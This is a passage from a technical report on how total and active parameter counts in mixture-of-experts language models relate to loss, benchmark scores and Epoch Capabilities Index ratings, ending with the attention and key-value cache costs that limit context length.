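The two models differ widely on some of the individual benchmarks behind the averages. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Ling-mini-beta scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0. Most of Ling-mini-beta's lead in code comes from HumanEval-Plus, where it scored 51.8 and the dense model 35.4. Those scores look odd, because HumanEval-Plus applies stricter tests to the problems in HumanEval, yet both models scored higher on it than on HumanEval. Without HumanEval-Plus, the lead in code shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.9.

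Even so, the result is strong evidence that total parameters matter, since the square-root rule would have equated Ling-mini-beta with a dense model of only 3.9 billion parameters. The comparison shows that 11 billion more total parameters can make up for 5 billion fewer active ones. But it doesn't show how much each count contributes by itself, because the two models tested differ in both counts, as well as in width and depth.

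### When a larger total stops helping

A developer can also raise the ratio of total to active parameters without adding experts, by moving computation from attention and dense layers into the experts. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, using more than 670 models at six compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Every model had 288 experts, of which the router selected eight. The largest combination in their main grid works out at about 25 billion total parameters.

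The experiments tested ratios of total to active parameters from 12 to 30. At all six budgets, loss barely changed between ratios of 18 and 25. Within that range, a model can have 39% more total parameters than another with the same active count and be no better at predicting text.

This plateau is consistent with the gains that Tian and colleagues got from extra experts. With the number of experts fixed, a higher ratio leaves less computation for attention and the dense layers, and at some point that computation matters more than a higher ratio. A large total is therefore worth less if the developer reaches it by reducing computation in the rest of the network. DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 18 is at the edge of the plateau, and LongCat-2.0's ratio of 33 is slightly above the highest value that this experimental set-up allows.

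Wan and colleagues chose eight of 288 because large released models use similar settings. They did not test whether this was the best choice at their own scale. They measured only loss, and they say it is unresolved whether the designs with the lowest loss would also do best on actual tasks.

### Equal training text

In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, Liew and colleagues trained every model on the same 9 billion tokens. They combined seven network sizes with nine expert settings, from 2 of 32 experts active to 16 of 256, which produced models with 30 million to 3 billion total parameters. They then measured how well different parameter counts predicted the loss, using R², the share of the variation in loss that a formula accounts for.

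| Formula based on | R² |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 0.641 |
| Total parameters | 0.926 |
| Total and active parameters | 0.979 |
| Total parameters and expert sparsity | 0.983 |
| Total parameters, number of experts, number selected | 0.985 |

Expert sparsity here is the number of experts divided by the number selected, so a model that uses 8 of 128 has a value of 16. The fitted law is

loss ∝ (total)<sup>−0.052</sup> × (expert sparsity)<sup>0.018</sup> × (number of experts)<sup>0.005</sup>.

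Doubling total parameters lowers the loss by 3.5%. Doubling expert sparsity at a fixed total raises the loss by 1.3%, because fewer parameters are active. Doubling both the number of experts and the number selected raises it by 0.35%. Liew and colleagues attribute this last increase to fewer active parameters too, because adding experts at a fixed total requires a narrower or shallower network, which uses fewer parameters for each token.

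The penalty for more experts is about as large as the noise. In a related test, retraining with a different random seed changed the loss by around 0.4%. Having more experts still seems to hurt, since models with 8 of 128 experts active consistently beat models with 16 of 256 in a second round of training on up to 50 billion tokens.

The gap between the R² values of 0.926 and 0.641 makes active parameters look less important than they are. For a network of a given width and depth, the expert settings changed the total by up to a factor of seven but the active count by less than a factor of three, because attention runs for every token regardless of routing. The active count therefore had less chance to account for the results. The R² values depend on which models the researchers chose to train, and a different set could have narrowed the gap.

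### Recall and reasoning on artificial tasks

To test whether facts depend on total parameters and reasoning on active ones, Jelassi and colleagues used two artificial tasks modelled on their theorems.

The recall experiment trained small dense and MoE models on made-up phone books that paired five-letter names with eight-digit numbers. It measured the largest book for which a model could reproduce at least 90% of the numbers. This capacity increased with total parameters, regardless of how many were active. An MoE model with 42 million active parameters, whose router picked only 2 of 64 experts, did better than a dense model ten times that size.

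In the reasoning test, the models trained on a million examples of finding the shortest path between two points in a 50-point network, then had to solve new problems of the same kind. Adding experts improved accuracy little, while making the models wider improved it more. Accuracy followed active parameters more closely than total parameters, but width and active parameters always rose together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

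### Recall and reasoning in language models

Jelassi and colleagues then trained ordinary language models, with up to a few billion parameters, on about 65 billion tokens of general text or mathematics. The MoE models roughly matched dense models with the same total parameters on factual questions, but fell behind them on commonsense and maths questions. This comparison favours the dense models, which do many times more arithmetic per token. The MoE models also showed a larger gap in performance between maths problems they had trained on and new ones, which suggests they had memorised more of the solutions.

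In a larger study, *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that extra experts can make reasoning worse. They trained every model in their main series on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical, and varied the width, the number of experts (8 to 256) and the number selected per token (2 to 16). One of their largest models, with 128 experts, has about 52 billion total parameters by its stated dimensions.

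Adding experts always lowered the training loss and steadily improved scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose at first and then fell as the number of experts kept growing. Sparser models still did better at maths when the active count was fixed at a low value, but denser models did better when it was fixed at a high one. A second set of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed the same reversal on programming problems.

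Nakamura and colleagues draw two principles from this:

- **Active compute.** Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token solved more maths problems. On trivia it made no difference.
- **Tokens per parameter.** Trivia scores kept improving as the amount of training text per total parameter fell. Maths scores peaked at around 20 tokens per total parameter, which for 125 billion tokens means a model with about 6 billion.

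Their explanation is that the router sends each expert only part of the text. If it picks 2 of 8 experts, each trains on about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens. If it picks 2 of 128, each trains on about 2 billion. Extra experts still give the model more room for facts, but each may get too few examples to learn a general method. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that MoE models overfit more to repeated data, so training on the same text again can't fully solve the problem.

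The decline in maths is fairly robust. It remained when each model answered a problem 128 times and the researchers took the most common answer. It also remained after brief reinforcement learning on maths problems, and after the researchers removed the main sources of GSM8K-style problems from the training text. Combining these last two changes altered the pattern somewhat. Selecting more experts only after training, when running the model, brought no lasting gain.

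The two principles are less well supported. Every model in the series trained on 125 billion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter depends only on the total parameter count. The results therefore can't distinguish a rule about the ratio from a best model size for this particular body of text. In one additional run, Nakamura and colleagues changed the ratio while keeping the total at roughly 7 billion parameters. They increased the training text from 125 billion to 1 trillion tokens, which raised the ratio from about 18 tokens per parameter to about 140.

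| Benchmark | 125 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9% | 53.5% |
| HellaSwag | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 31.8% | 36.3% |
| GSM-Plus (harder variants of GSM8K) | 18.8% | 21.4% |

Training on far more than 20 tokens per parameter did not harm maths performance, but the extra text improved recall much more than maths. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to the added text being mostly general web pages. If so, the amount of suitable text matters for reasoning, and the number of tokens per parameter alone can be misleading.

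The principle about active compute also has a rival explanation, because differences in reasoning between models with equal loss can come from ordinary training settings as well as from the number of active parameters. Among models with the same architecture and equal loss, those trained with a lower learning rate were better at maths.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

| Study | Varied | Held constant | Largest scale | Main result |
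|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | Sparsity, total size | Training compute | 10²¹ FLOP | More sparsity lowers loss; best total rises, best active count falls |
| Tian and colleagues | Number and size of experts | Compute per token, budget | 28 billion total | Loss falls as the active share falls to 0.8% |
| Wan and colleagues | Division of the network between experts and other parts | Budget, 8 of 288 experts | About 25 billion total | Loss flat at 18 to 25 total parameters per active one |
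| Liew and colleagues | Size, experts, number selected | 9 billion tokens | 3 billion total | Total predicts loss best; more active parameters help at a fixed total |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Width, experts, number selected | 125 billion tokens | About 52 billion total | Recall improves with more experts; maths peaks, then declines |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Width, experts | About 65 billion tokens, 2 experts per token | A few billion total | Recall follows total; reasoning depends more on active |

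The studies largely agree that adding experts lowers loss when the active count stays the same, whether the design fixes compute or training text. Tian and colleagues and Liew and colleagues give different advice on sparsity because they assume different budgets, but both recommend adding the kind of parameter their budget doesn't limit. Tian and colleagues recommend more sparsity, which means more total parameters when computation per token is fixed, while Liew and colleagues recommend less, which means more active parameters when memory is fixed.

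The studies differ more on how much weight each count should get. In the experiments of Ludziejewski and colleagues, which used a few large experts, total parameters got about one third of the weight in estimating the size of the equivalent dense model, and active parameters got two thirds. Rewriting the law of Liew and colleagues in terms of the two counts gives total parameters about two thirds. The match between Ling-mini-beta and the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model implies almost the same weight, 0.65. Both newer studies used smaller and more numerous experts, which is the most likely reason for the shift, although the amount of training text differed too. If that is right, the active count is a weaker indicator of capability for current designs than for older ones.

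The conflict over reasoning is harder to settle. Three studies compared models at equal loss. Nakamura and colleagues found that models with more active parameters were better at maths. Jelassi and colleagues found that dense and MoE models did about equally well on commonsense and maths, while MoE models did better on facts. Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity had no effect on most of their tasks. The main exception was reading comprehension, where denser models did better, but Ling-mini-beta beat its dense counterpart on reading comprehension at almost equal loss.

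Part of the confusion comes from differences between the tests. Abnar and colleagues measured reading comprehension mostly with sets of questions about a supplied passage, such as SQuAD, while Tian and colleagues used RACE, a set of multiple-choice school exams. A label such as "world knowledge" can cover rare facts in one study and school science in another.

The amount of training text probably explains more. Ling-mini-beta had 57 training tokens for each total parameter, and it scored slightly higher in maths than a dense model with seven times as many active parameters. The largest models of Nakamura and colleagues had only 2 to 3 tokens per parameter and did worse in maths. Extra experts may therefore harm reasoning mainly when there is too little text to train them, a possibility that Nakamura and colleagues also raise. These results weaken the simple claim that reasoning follows active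 parameters. But the 12-point deficit on BBH is a reason not to drop that claim altogether, because it is much larger than any of the differences in the group averages.

When the amount of training text is fixed, a model with more active parameters also receives more training compute. Nakamura and colleagues can therefore show that using more compute per token helps with maths, but not that a developer with a fixed compute budget should use it that way instead of training on more text.

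### Whether the results hold for trillion-parameter models

LongCat-2.0 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is about 2,000 times the compute used for Ling-mini-beta, 10,000 times the largest compute budget of Abnar and colleagues, and more than 30,000 times that of Wan and colleagues. Applying these experiments' results to the largest models therefore means extrapolating far beyond the compute they tested.

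Tian and colleagues fitted their scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and it correctly predicted the outcome for Ling-mini-beta, which used about 17 times as much compute. Abnar and colleagues' formula extrapolated less well. Its R² was 0.99 on the models used to fit it, which had sparsity of up to 95%, but only 0.68 on models with 98% sparsity. LongCat-2.0 has 98.4% sparsity by the same definition, which is above the level where the formula had already become less accurate.

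Liew and colleagues compared their law's predictions with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a released model from Alibaba with 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters. They used the law to find the best design within that model's memory and computation limits. It predicted 128 experts with 7 selected, and Alibaba had used 128 with 8. The law therefore agrees closely with one developer's choice, but this doesn't show that the choice was best, because nobody trained the alternatives at that size.

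The direction of the effect on loss probably holds at larger scales. Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of MoE models grew with the compute budget, and Abnar and colleagues saw no sign of it fading across the range they tested. The exact numbers, such as the best ratio of total to active parameters or the weight given to each count, are much less likely to hold.

The decline in reasoning may be less of a problem for the largest models than the small experiments suggest. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion total parameters and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, or about 22 tokens per parameter. That is close to the ratio at which Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning peaked, and far above the 2 or 3 at which their largest models did badly.

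Current models are also trained with much more reinforcement learning than the 105 steps that Nakamura and colleagues applied, and they work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Abnar and colleagues tested whether this extra computation helps the Qwen1.5 family on GSM8K. They used worked examples of different lengths to make the models write shorter or longer answers. Longer answers helped all the models, and raised the 14-billion-parameter dense model's score from about 20% to 70%. The one MoE model gained more per added word than expected from dense models with a similar active count. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single model, and Nakamura and colleagues found that taking a vote over many answers did not fix the weaker performance of their sparsest models. None of these experiments tested whether long reasoning makes up for a small active count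 at the trillion-parameter scale.

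## Size and benchmark scores across released models

Released models are the only evidence on how size relates to capability at a trillion parameters, since nobody has published controlled experiments at that scale. A developer usually changes the training text, compute and design along with the size between releases, so a higher score can have several causes. Developers also publish results on different benchmarks, so their models are hard to compare without a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to provide one.

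### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. Few models have results on all of them, and a simple average would favour models that happened to take the easy ones. The method avoids this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

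expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(C − D)</sup>).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer program fits C, D and s to all the known results at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link them. If models X and Y were both scored on one benchmark, and Y and Z on another, Y's results show how much harder the second benchmark is.

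Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a 10-point gap should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes about half the time.

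A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Developers report some of these results themselves and may have picked favourable ones, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and independent leaderboards. It also mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for benchmarks, which would inflate those models' scores relative to closed models.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmark scores reflect more than one dimension of skill, and fits a version of the index with four dimensions. If total parameters mainly help a model recall facts, an index dominated by mathematics, coding and reasoning will understate their value.

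### Ten open-weight models

The table lists ten mixture-of-experts models from 2025 and 2026. The scores, with 90% ranges in brackets, come from Epoch AI, and the sizes and context windows come from the developers. The DeepSeek-V3 entry is the March 2025 version. The comparison by active parameters leaves out Kimi K3.

| Model | Released | Total | Active | Context window (tokens) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
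| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 Mar 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 128,000 | 137.1 (134.0–138.7) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 Apr 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 1 million | 133.0 (128.5–135.0) |
| Kimi K2 | 12 Jul 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 128,000 | 140.6 (137.4–142.4) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 256,000 | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 Aug 2025 | 117 billion | 5 billion | 128,000 | 140.7 (135.9–143.5) |
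| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 256,000 | 148.2 (146.7–149.4) |
| GLM-5 | 11 Feb 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 200,000 | 146.2 (144.5–147.9) |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 16 Feb 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 256,000 | 147.2 (145.1–148.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1 million | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | – | 1 million | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) |

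Of the four measures, release date matches the models' ECI ranking most closely. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). The rank correlation with the ECI is 0.94 for release date, 0.56 for total parameters, 0.50 for context window and 0.38 for active parameters.

Total parameters correlate more strongly with benchmark scores than active parameters do only because of Kimi K3. Without that model, the correlation for total parameters drops to 0.39, the same as for active parameters. The correlation for context window depends just as heavily on Llama 4 Maverick, which had a million-token window and the lowest score in the table. Leaving it out raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.93.

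Such swings are normal with only ten models. The ten are mostly well-known flagships rather than a random sample of open-weight models, but even in a random sample of that size, a correlation of 0.56 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. The scores are also uncertain, and the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models mostly overlap.

The main difficulty is that size, compute and release date rise together, which a larger sample would not change. The two largest models in the table are also the two newest. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3, so its higher score could come from its size, the extra compute or 13 months of better methods. Comparing models released within a few weeks of each other would reduce the problem.

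- **July and August 2025.** Kimi K2 has nearly nine times the total parameters of gpt-oss-120b, but the same score. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, with less than a quarter of Kimi K2's total, scored 4 points higher than either.
- **January and February 2026.** Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B are within 2 points of one another, although the largest has 2.6 times the total parameters of the smallest.
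- **April 2026.** Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, came out four days before DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion. It scored 151.0, which is 1.8 points higher but within the uncertainty.

The models in each group were released at about the same time, and in no group did the largest model have a clear lead. The models also come from different companies and differ in data and training methods, so these comparisons can't show that the extra parameters were useless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, might have scored lower with only a trillion parameters. But total parameters predicted the ranking within each group little better than chance.

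### Different sizes from the same developer

Size predicts scores much better within a family of models that one developer trained similarly. For example, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, in six sizes between September and November 2024. Epoch AI's scores for these models rise with each increase in size.

| Parameters | ECI |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 102.4 |
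| 3 billion | 107.2 |
| 7 billion | 112.7 |
| 14 billion | 116.1 |
| 32 billion | 119.2 |

The gains shrink as the models grow. Going from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters added 15 points, while going from 14 to 32 billion added 3. The smallest model's score is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 63 to 99, but the gains also shrink in Meta's Llama 3.1, where going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 10 points and going from 70 to 405 billion added 3.5.

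These models are dense, so a larger one also performs more operations on each training token. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1-405B used almost five times the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter version. Comparisons within a family therefore measure the combined effect of more parameters and more compute. The combined effect is relevant to a buyer choosing between two sizes of the same model, but it overestimates how much parameters contribute by themselves.

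Larger models don't outscore smaller ones as reliably among recent mixture-of-experts models, even within one family. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, which has 975 billion total parameters according to the investor Tunguz, and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on the same day. Inkling-Small scored 150.2 and Inkling 148.7, a difference well within the uncertainty. At DeepSeek, three months of further work more than made up for V4 Flash's smaller size. The updated version from 31 July 2026 scored 154.4, 5 points above the larger V4-Pro from April, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

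### Equal sizes, different scores

When models are the same size, any difference in their scores must come from something else. DeepSeek released seven versions of its V3 design within a year, all with about 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. The scores below are from Epoch AI's index. The V3.1 score comes from an earlier run, but the other versions' scores changed by about 0.2 points or less between the two runs.

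| Version | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 3.3 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) |
| R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 3.5 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) |
| V3, updated | 24 Mar 2025 | 3.3 | 137.1 (134.0–138.7) |
| R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.0 (140.0–143.4) |
| V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | 3.6 | 138.9 (136.1–150.7) |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 Sep 2025 | 4.2 | 145.0 (142.5–146.8) |
| V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 (144.8–147.7) |

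The score rose by 13 points with no meaningful change in total or active parameters. That gain is two thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-5's scores, and larger than the 9-point gap between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, which is almost three times as large a model. Epoch AI estimates that training compute increased by about 27%.

The first step, from V3 to R1, is the easiest to interpret. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, which taught it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. R1 came out 25 days after V3, used about 6% more compute and scored 6.6 points higher, and the ranges of the two scores don't overlap. The updated V3 of March 2025 scored 4 points higher than the original but wasn't a reasoning model, so other changes in training also matter. The later steps are harder to interpret because DeepSeek changed several things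 at once, including the attention mechanism in V3.2-Exp. Some of the total gain may also reflect optimisation for benchmarks.

Models of the same size from different companies can also score very differently. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B have nearly the same parameter counts, about 400 billion total and 17 billion active. The Qwen model came out ten months later and scored 14 points higher. Moonshot's K2 and K2.5 have the same counts as each other, but K2.5 used almost twice the training compute and scored 7.6 points higher. The extra compute, which parameter counts don't show, may well explain part of the gain.

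### The effect of reasoning before answering

R1 scores higher than V3 both because reinforcement learning changed the values of its parameters and because it writes many more tokens for each question. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B with the same parameter counts, one that reasons at length ("Thinking") and one that answers directly ("Instruct"). Epoch AI scores Thinking at 144.8 and Instruct at 139.0. Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months after Kimi K2, scored 5.5 points higher. In all three pairs, the reasoning model scored 5.5 to 6.6 points higher than the other model.

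The parameters must stay the same to isolate the second effect. Many recent models have an effort setting that controls how much they write before answering. The main ECI table doesn't show the effect of this setting because Epoch AI pools results across effort levels, giving GPT-5 the same score of 150 at minimal, low, medium and high effort.

In OpenAI's own 2025 tests of gpt-oss-120b, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, from about 50% to over 90%. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, rose from about 67% to 80%. The model's parameters were the same at both settings. The smaller gain on GPQA Diamond fits the idea that extra reasoning helps most when a problem can be worked out step by step, and less when the answer depends on factual knowledge.

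Active parameters indicate how much computation a model does per token, but the computation per answer also depends on how many tokens it writes. Kimi K2 does about six times as much arithmetic per token as gpt-oss-120b, but if gpt-oss-120b writes ten times as many tokens, it does more arithmetic in total. This may partly explain why the two have the same ECI, since gpt-oss-120b reasons before answering and the original Kimi K2 did not. Comparing active parameters is therefore a nearly meaningless way to compare the computation of a reasoning model with that of a model that answers directly.

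### The Densing Law

If models of a given size keep getting better, then a given score needs fewer and fewer parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast. They work at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, the company behind the small MiniCPM models. Their measure, capability density, is

density = effective parameters / actual parameters.

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same benchmark score. Its density is the effective count divided by its actual count, so a 7-billion-parameter model that matches a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

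Nobody trained reference models at every size, so Xiao and colleagues estimated the effective count from a curve:

1. They trained six small dense models, with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured each model's loss on the worked answers to benchmark questions and fitted the Chinchilla formula to it, without the constant L<sub>0</sub>.
2. Models this small score close to random guessing on the benchmarks, so the relation between loss and score had to come from elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues used stronger MiniCPM models of up to 4 billion parameters and fitted an S-shaped curve.
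3. They ran both formulas backwards. A model's benchmark score gives a loss, and the loss gives the number of parameters that a reference model would need if it trained on a trillion tokens.
4. They divided this number by the model's actual parameter count.

They applied the method to 29 open base models, meaning models without the later training that turns them into assistants. The benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), BBH (reasoning), MATH, and two sets of programming problems. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. Xiao and colleagues then fitted a line through the densest models at each date:

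ln(maximum density) = A × t + B,

where t is the time in days. They found A ≈ 0.0073, which means that the maximum density doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. The journal version, published in November 2025, covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, as Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports. At that rate, a given score needs about eleven times fewer parameters after a year.

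The law describes the densest models, so an average new model may not follow it. Xiao and colleagues also found that compressing a large model does not reliably produce a denser one. Of the compressed models they examined, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from.

The critics doubt the measurement more than the direction of the trend. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 LessWrong post mainly about another paper, objects that Xiao and colleagues calibrated density with tiny in-house models, did not control for obvious confounding factors and used statistical methods that exaggerate the significance of the result. The calibration objection is serious. Gemma-2-9B's density of about 3 implies an effective size of about 27 billion parameters, more than thirty times the size of the largest reference model. The calculation also assumes a trillion training tokens,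 about twenty times what that reference model received. A small error in the fitted exponents would therefore change the effective sizes considerably, though the doubling time would change less if the error affected all models similarly.

Part of the trend certainly comes from developers using more compute to train small models, a possibility raised in the same post. By Epoch AI's estimates, Meta used 18 times as much compute on Llama 3-8B in 2024 as on LLaMA-7B in 2023, and the ECI rose from 96 to 116. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to more and better training data. But compute can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft's phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, scored 117 with less than twice the compute of LLaMA-7B. Microsoft trained it on carefully filtered and synthetic text, which may have improved its benchmark scores more than its usefulness.

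Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on benchmarks is a weakness. Test questions can leak into training data, some developers tune their models to popular tests, and a different choice of benchmarks would change the growth rate. They also suggest that future measures of density compare computation per answer instead of parameters, because some models reason at length. Recall of rare facts is an exception to the law, since Li found that it has not improved over time in models of a given size.

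The law also assumes a single parameter count, so applying it to mixture-of-experts models can give contradictory results. Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, has about the same ECI as the May 2025 version of R1, with 22 times fewer total parameters but only 1.2 times fewer active ones. The law predicts a 7.5-fold reduction in parameters over that interval, which is much smaller than the reduction in total parameters and much larger than the reduction in active parameters.

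Two Qwen models with similar sparsity are easier to compare. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, has an ECI of 145.0, almost exactly that of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released nine months earlier. It has 6.7 times fewer total parameters and about 7 times fewer active ones, while the law predicts a 5.5-fold reduction over that period. One pair from one developer proves little, but the trend evidently continued after the period covered by the law's data. A parameter count is therefore hard to interpret without a release date. A trillion-parameter model from 2026 should score much higher than one from 2024, though it doesn't necessarily know more facts.

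### Kimi K3 and the capability ceiling

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet at 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and attributed its quality partly to its size. Xinhua's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "More parameters mean a higher ceiling for its capabilities". In Zhang's *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (2026), a representative says that nearly 3 trillion parameters let the model store more knowledge, "think deeper and answer more accurately".

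Theory and experiments support the claim about knowledge well. The claim about deeper thinking is more doubtful, because adding experts did little for reasoning in several experiments and sometimes made it worse.

Kimi K3 scored well in independent evaluations. Its ECI of 157.3 is the highest of the ten models in the table, 8 points above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model beat every other open-weight model in independent tests of intelligence, coding and work as an agent. Kimi K3 ranked below the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 (ECI 162.5) and GPT-5.6 Sol (ECI 161.1). Moonshot itself said that the model trailed those two in user experience.

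Moonshot's own results favor Kimi K3 more than the ECI does. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, while the two are tied in the ECI, at 157.3 and 157.7. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that, after accounting for the model's overperformance on benchmarks, its practical performance may be about what one would expect from a Kimi model of that size. On this view, size helped, but there was no gain beyond what size would predict.

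Moonshot's earlier models give a rough idea of how much of Kimi K3's gain could come from size. The score rose by 10.4 points in the nine months between Kimi K2 (July 2025) and Kimi K2.6 (April 2026), while total parameters stayed at about a trillion. Kimi K3 followed three months later and added another 6.3 points. At the earlier pace, better training and data alone would have added about 3 points. That leaves about 3 points for everything new in K3, which is little more than the uncertainty in its score. thezvi also notes that K3's preliminary ECI was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, where one might have expected it without knowing its size.

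Along with its new size, Kimi K3 has a new technique called Attention Residuals, which lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, according to the DeepLearning.AI article, a model with this technique matched a conventional one while using 20% less training compute. Such an improvement would raise a model's score at any size.

Smaller models came close to Kimi K3 within weeks. The updated DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 154.4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4, and both ranges overlap with Kimi K3's. Qwen 3.8 is nearly as large as Kimi K3, with 2.4 trillion parameters according to Tunguz, but the largest model in the DeepSeek V4 family has 1.6 trillion.

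None of this refutes Moonshot's claim, because a ceiling is the best score that a model of a given size could reach, and a benchmark measures only what one training run achieved. For example, DeepSeek's V3 scored 133 in December 2024, which might have looked like roughly the most that 671 billion parameters could do, but a year later a model in the same series with the same number of parameters scored 146. To test the claim, Moonshot would have to train a one-trillion-parameter model with K3's data, methods and compute, and keep improving both that model and K3 until neither got any better.

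## Advertised context length and usable context length

Llama 4 Maverick's low ECI showed that a model with a long context window isn't necessarily capable. Computation and memory mostly determine how long a developer can make the window, and a model that accepts a million tokens may still use them poorly.

### What limits a context window

In each attention layer, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every earlier token. The closer the match, the more weight the earlier token's value gets in the result. Because each token is compared with all earlier ones, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

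With long inputs, attention can take more computation than the calculations with a model's parameters. Llama 3.1 70B, a dense model from Meta, has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and each head uses vectors of 128 numbers. Comparing a token with one earlier token and adding in the earlier token's value takes 4 × 128 operations per head, or about 2.6 million FLOP across the whole model. The calculations with the parameters take 140 billion FLOP per token, regardless of input length. Attention matches that amount with about 53,000 earlier tokens, and would take 19 times as much with a million.

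Memory is the other limit. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the program running the model stores them instead of computing them again for each new token. This store is called the key-value cache. The number of bytes it needs per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. In Llama 3.1 70B, groups of eight attention heads share their keys and values, so there are only 8 key-value heads per layer. At 16-bit precision the cache takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, per token. That is 42 GB at the model's actual limit of 128,000 tokens. At a million tokens it would be 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the parameters occupy. Everyone using a server can share one copy of the parameters, but each conversation needs a cache of its own, so long inputs sharply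 reduce the number of people a server can handle at once.

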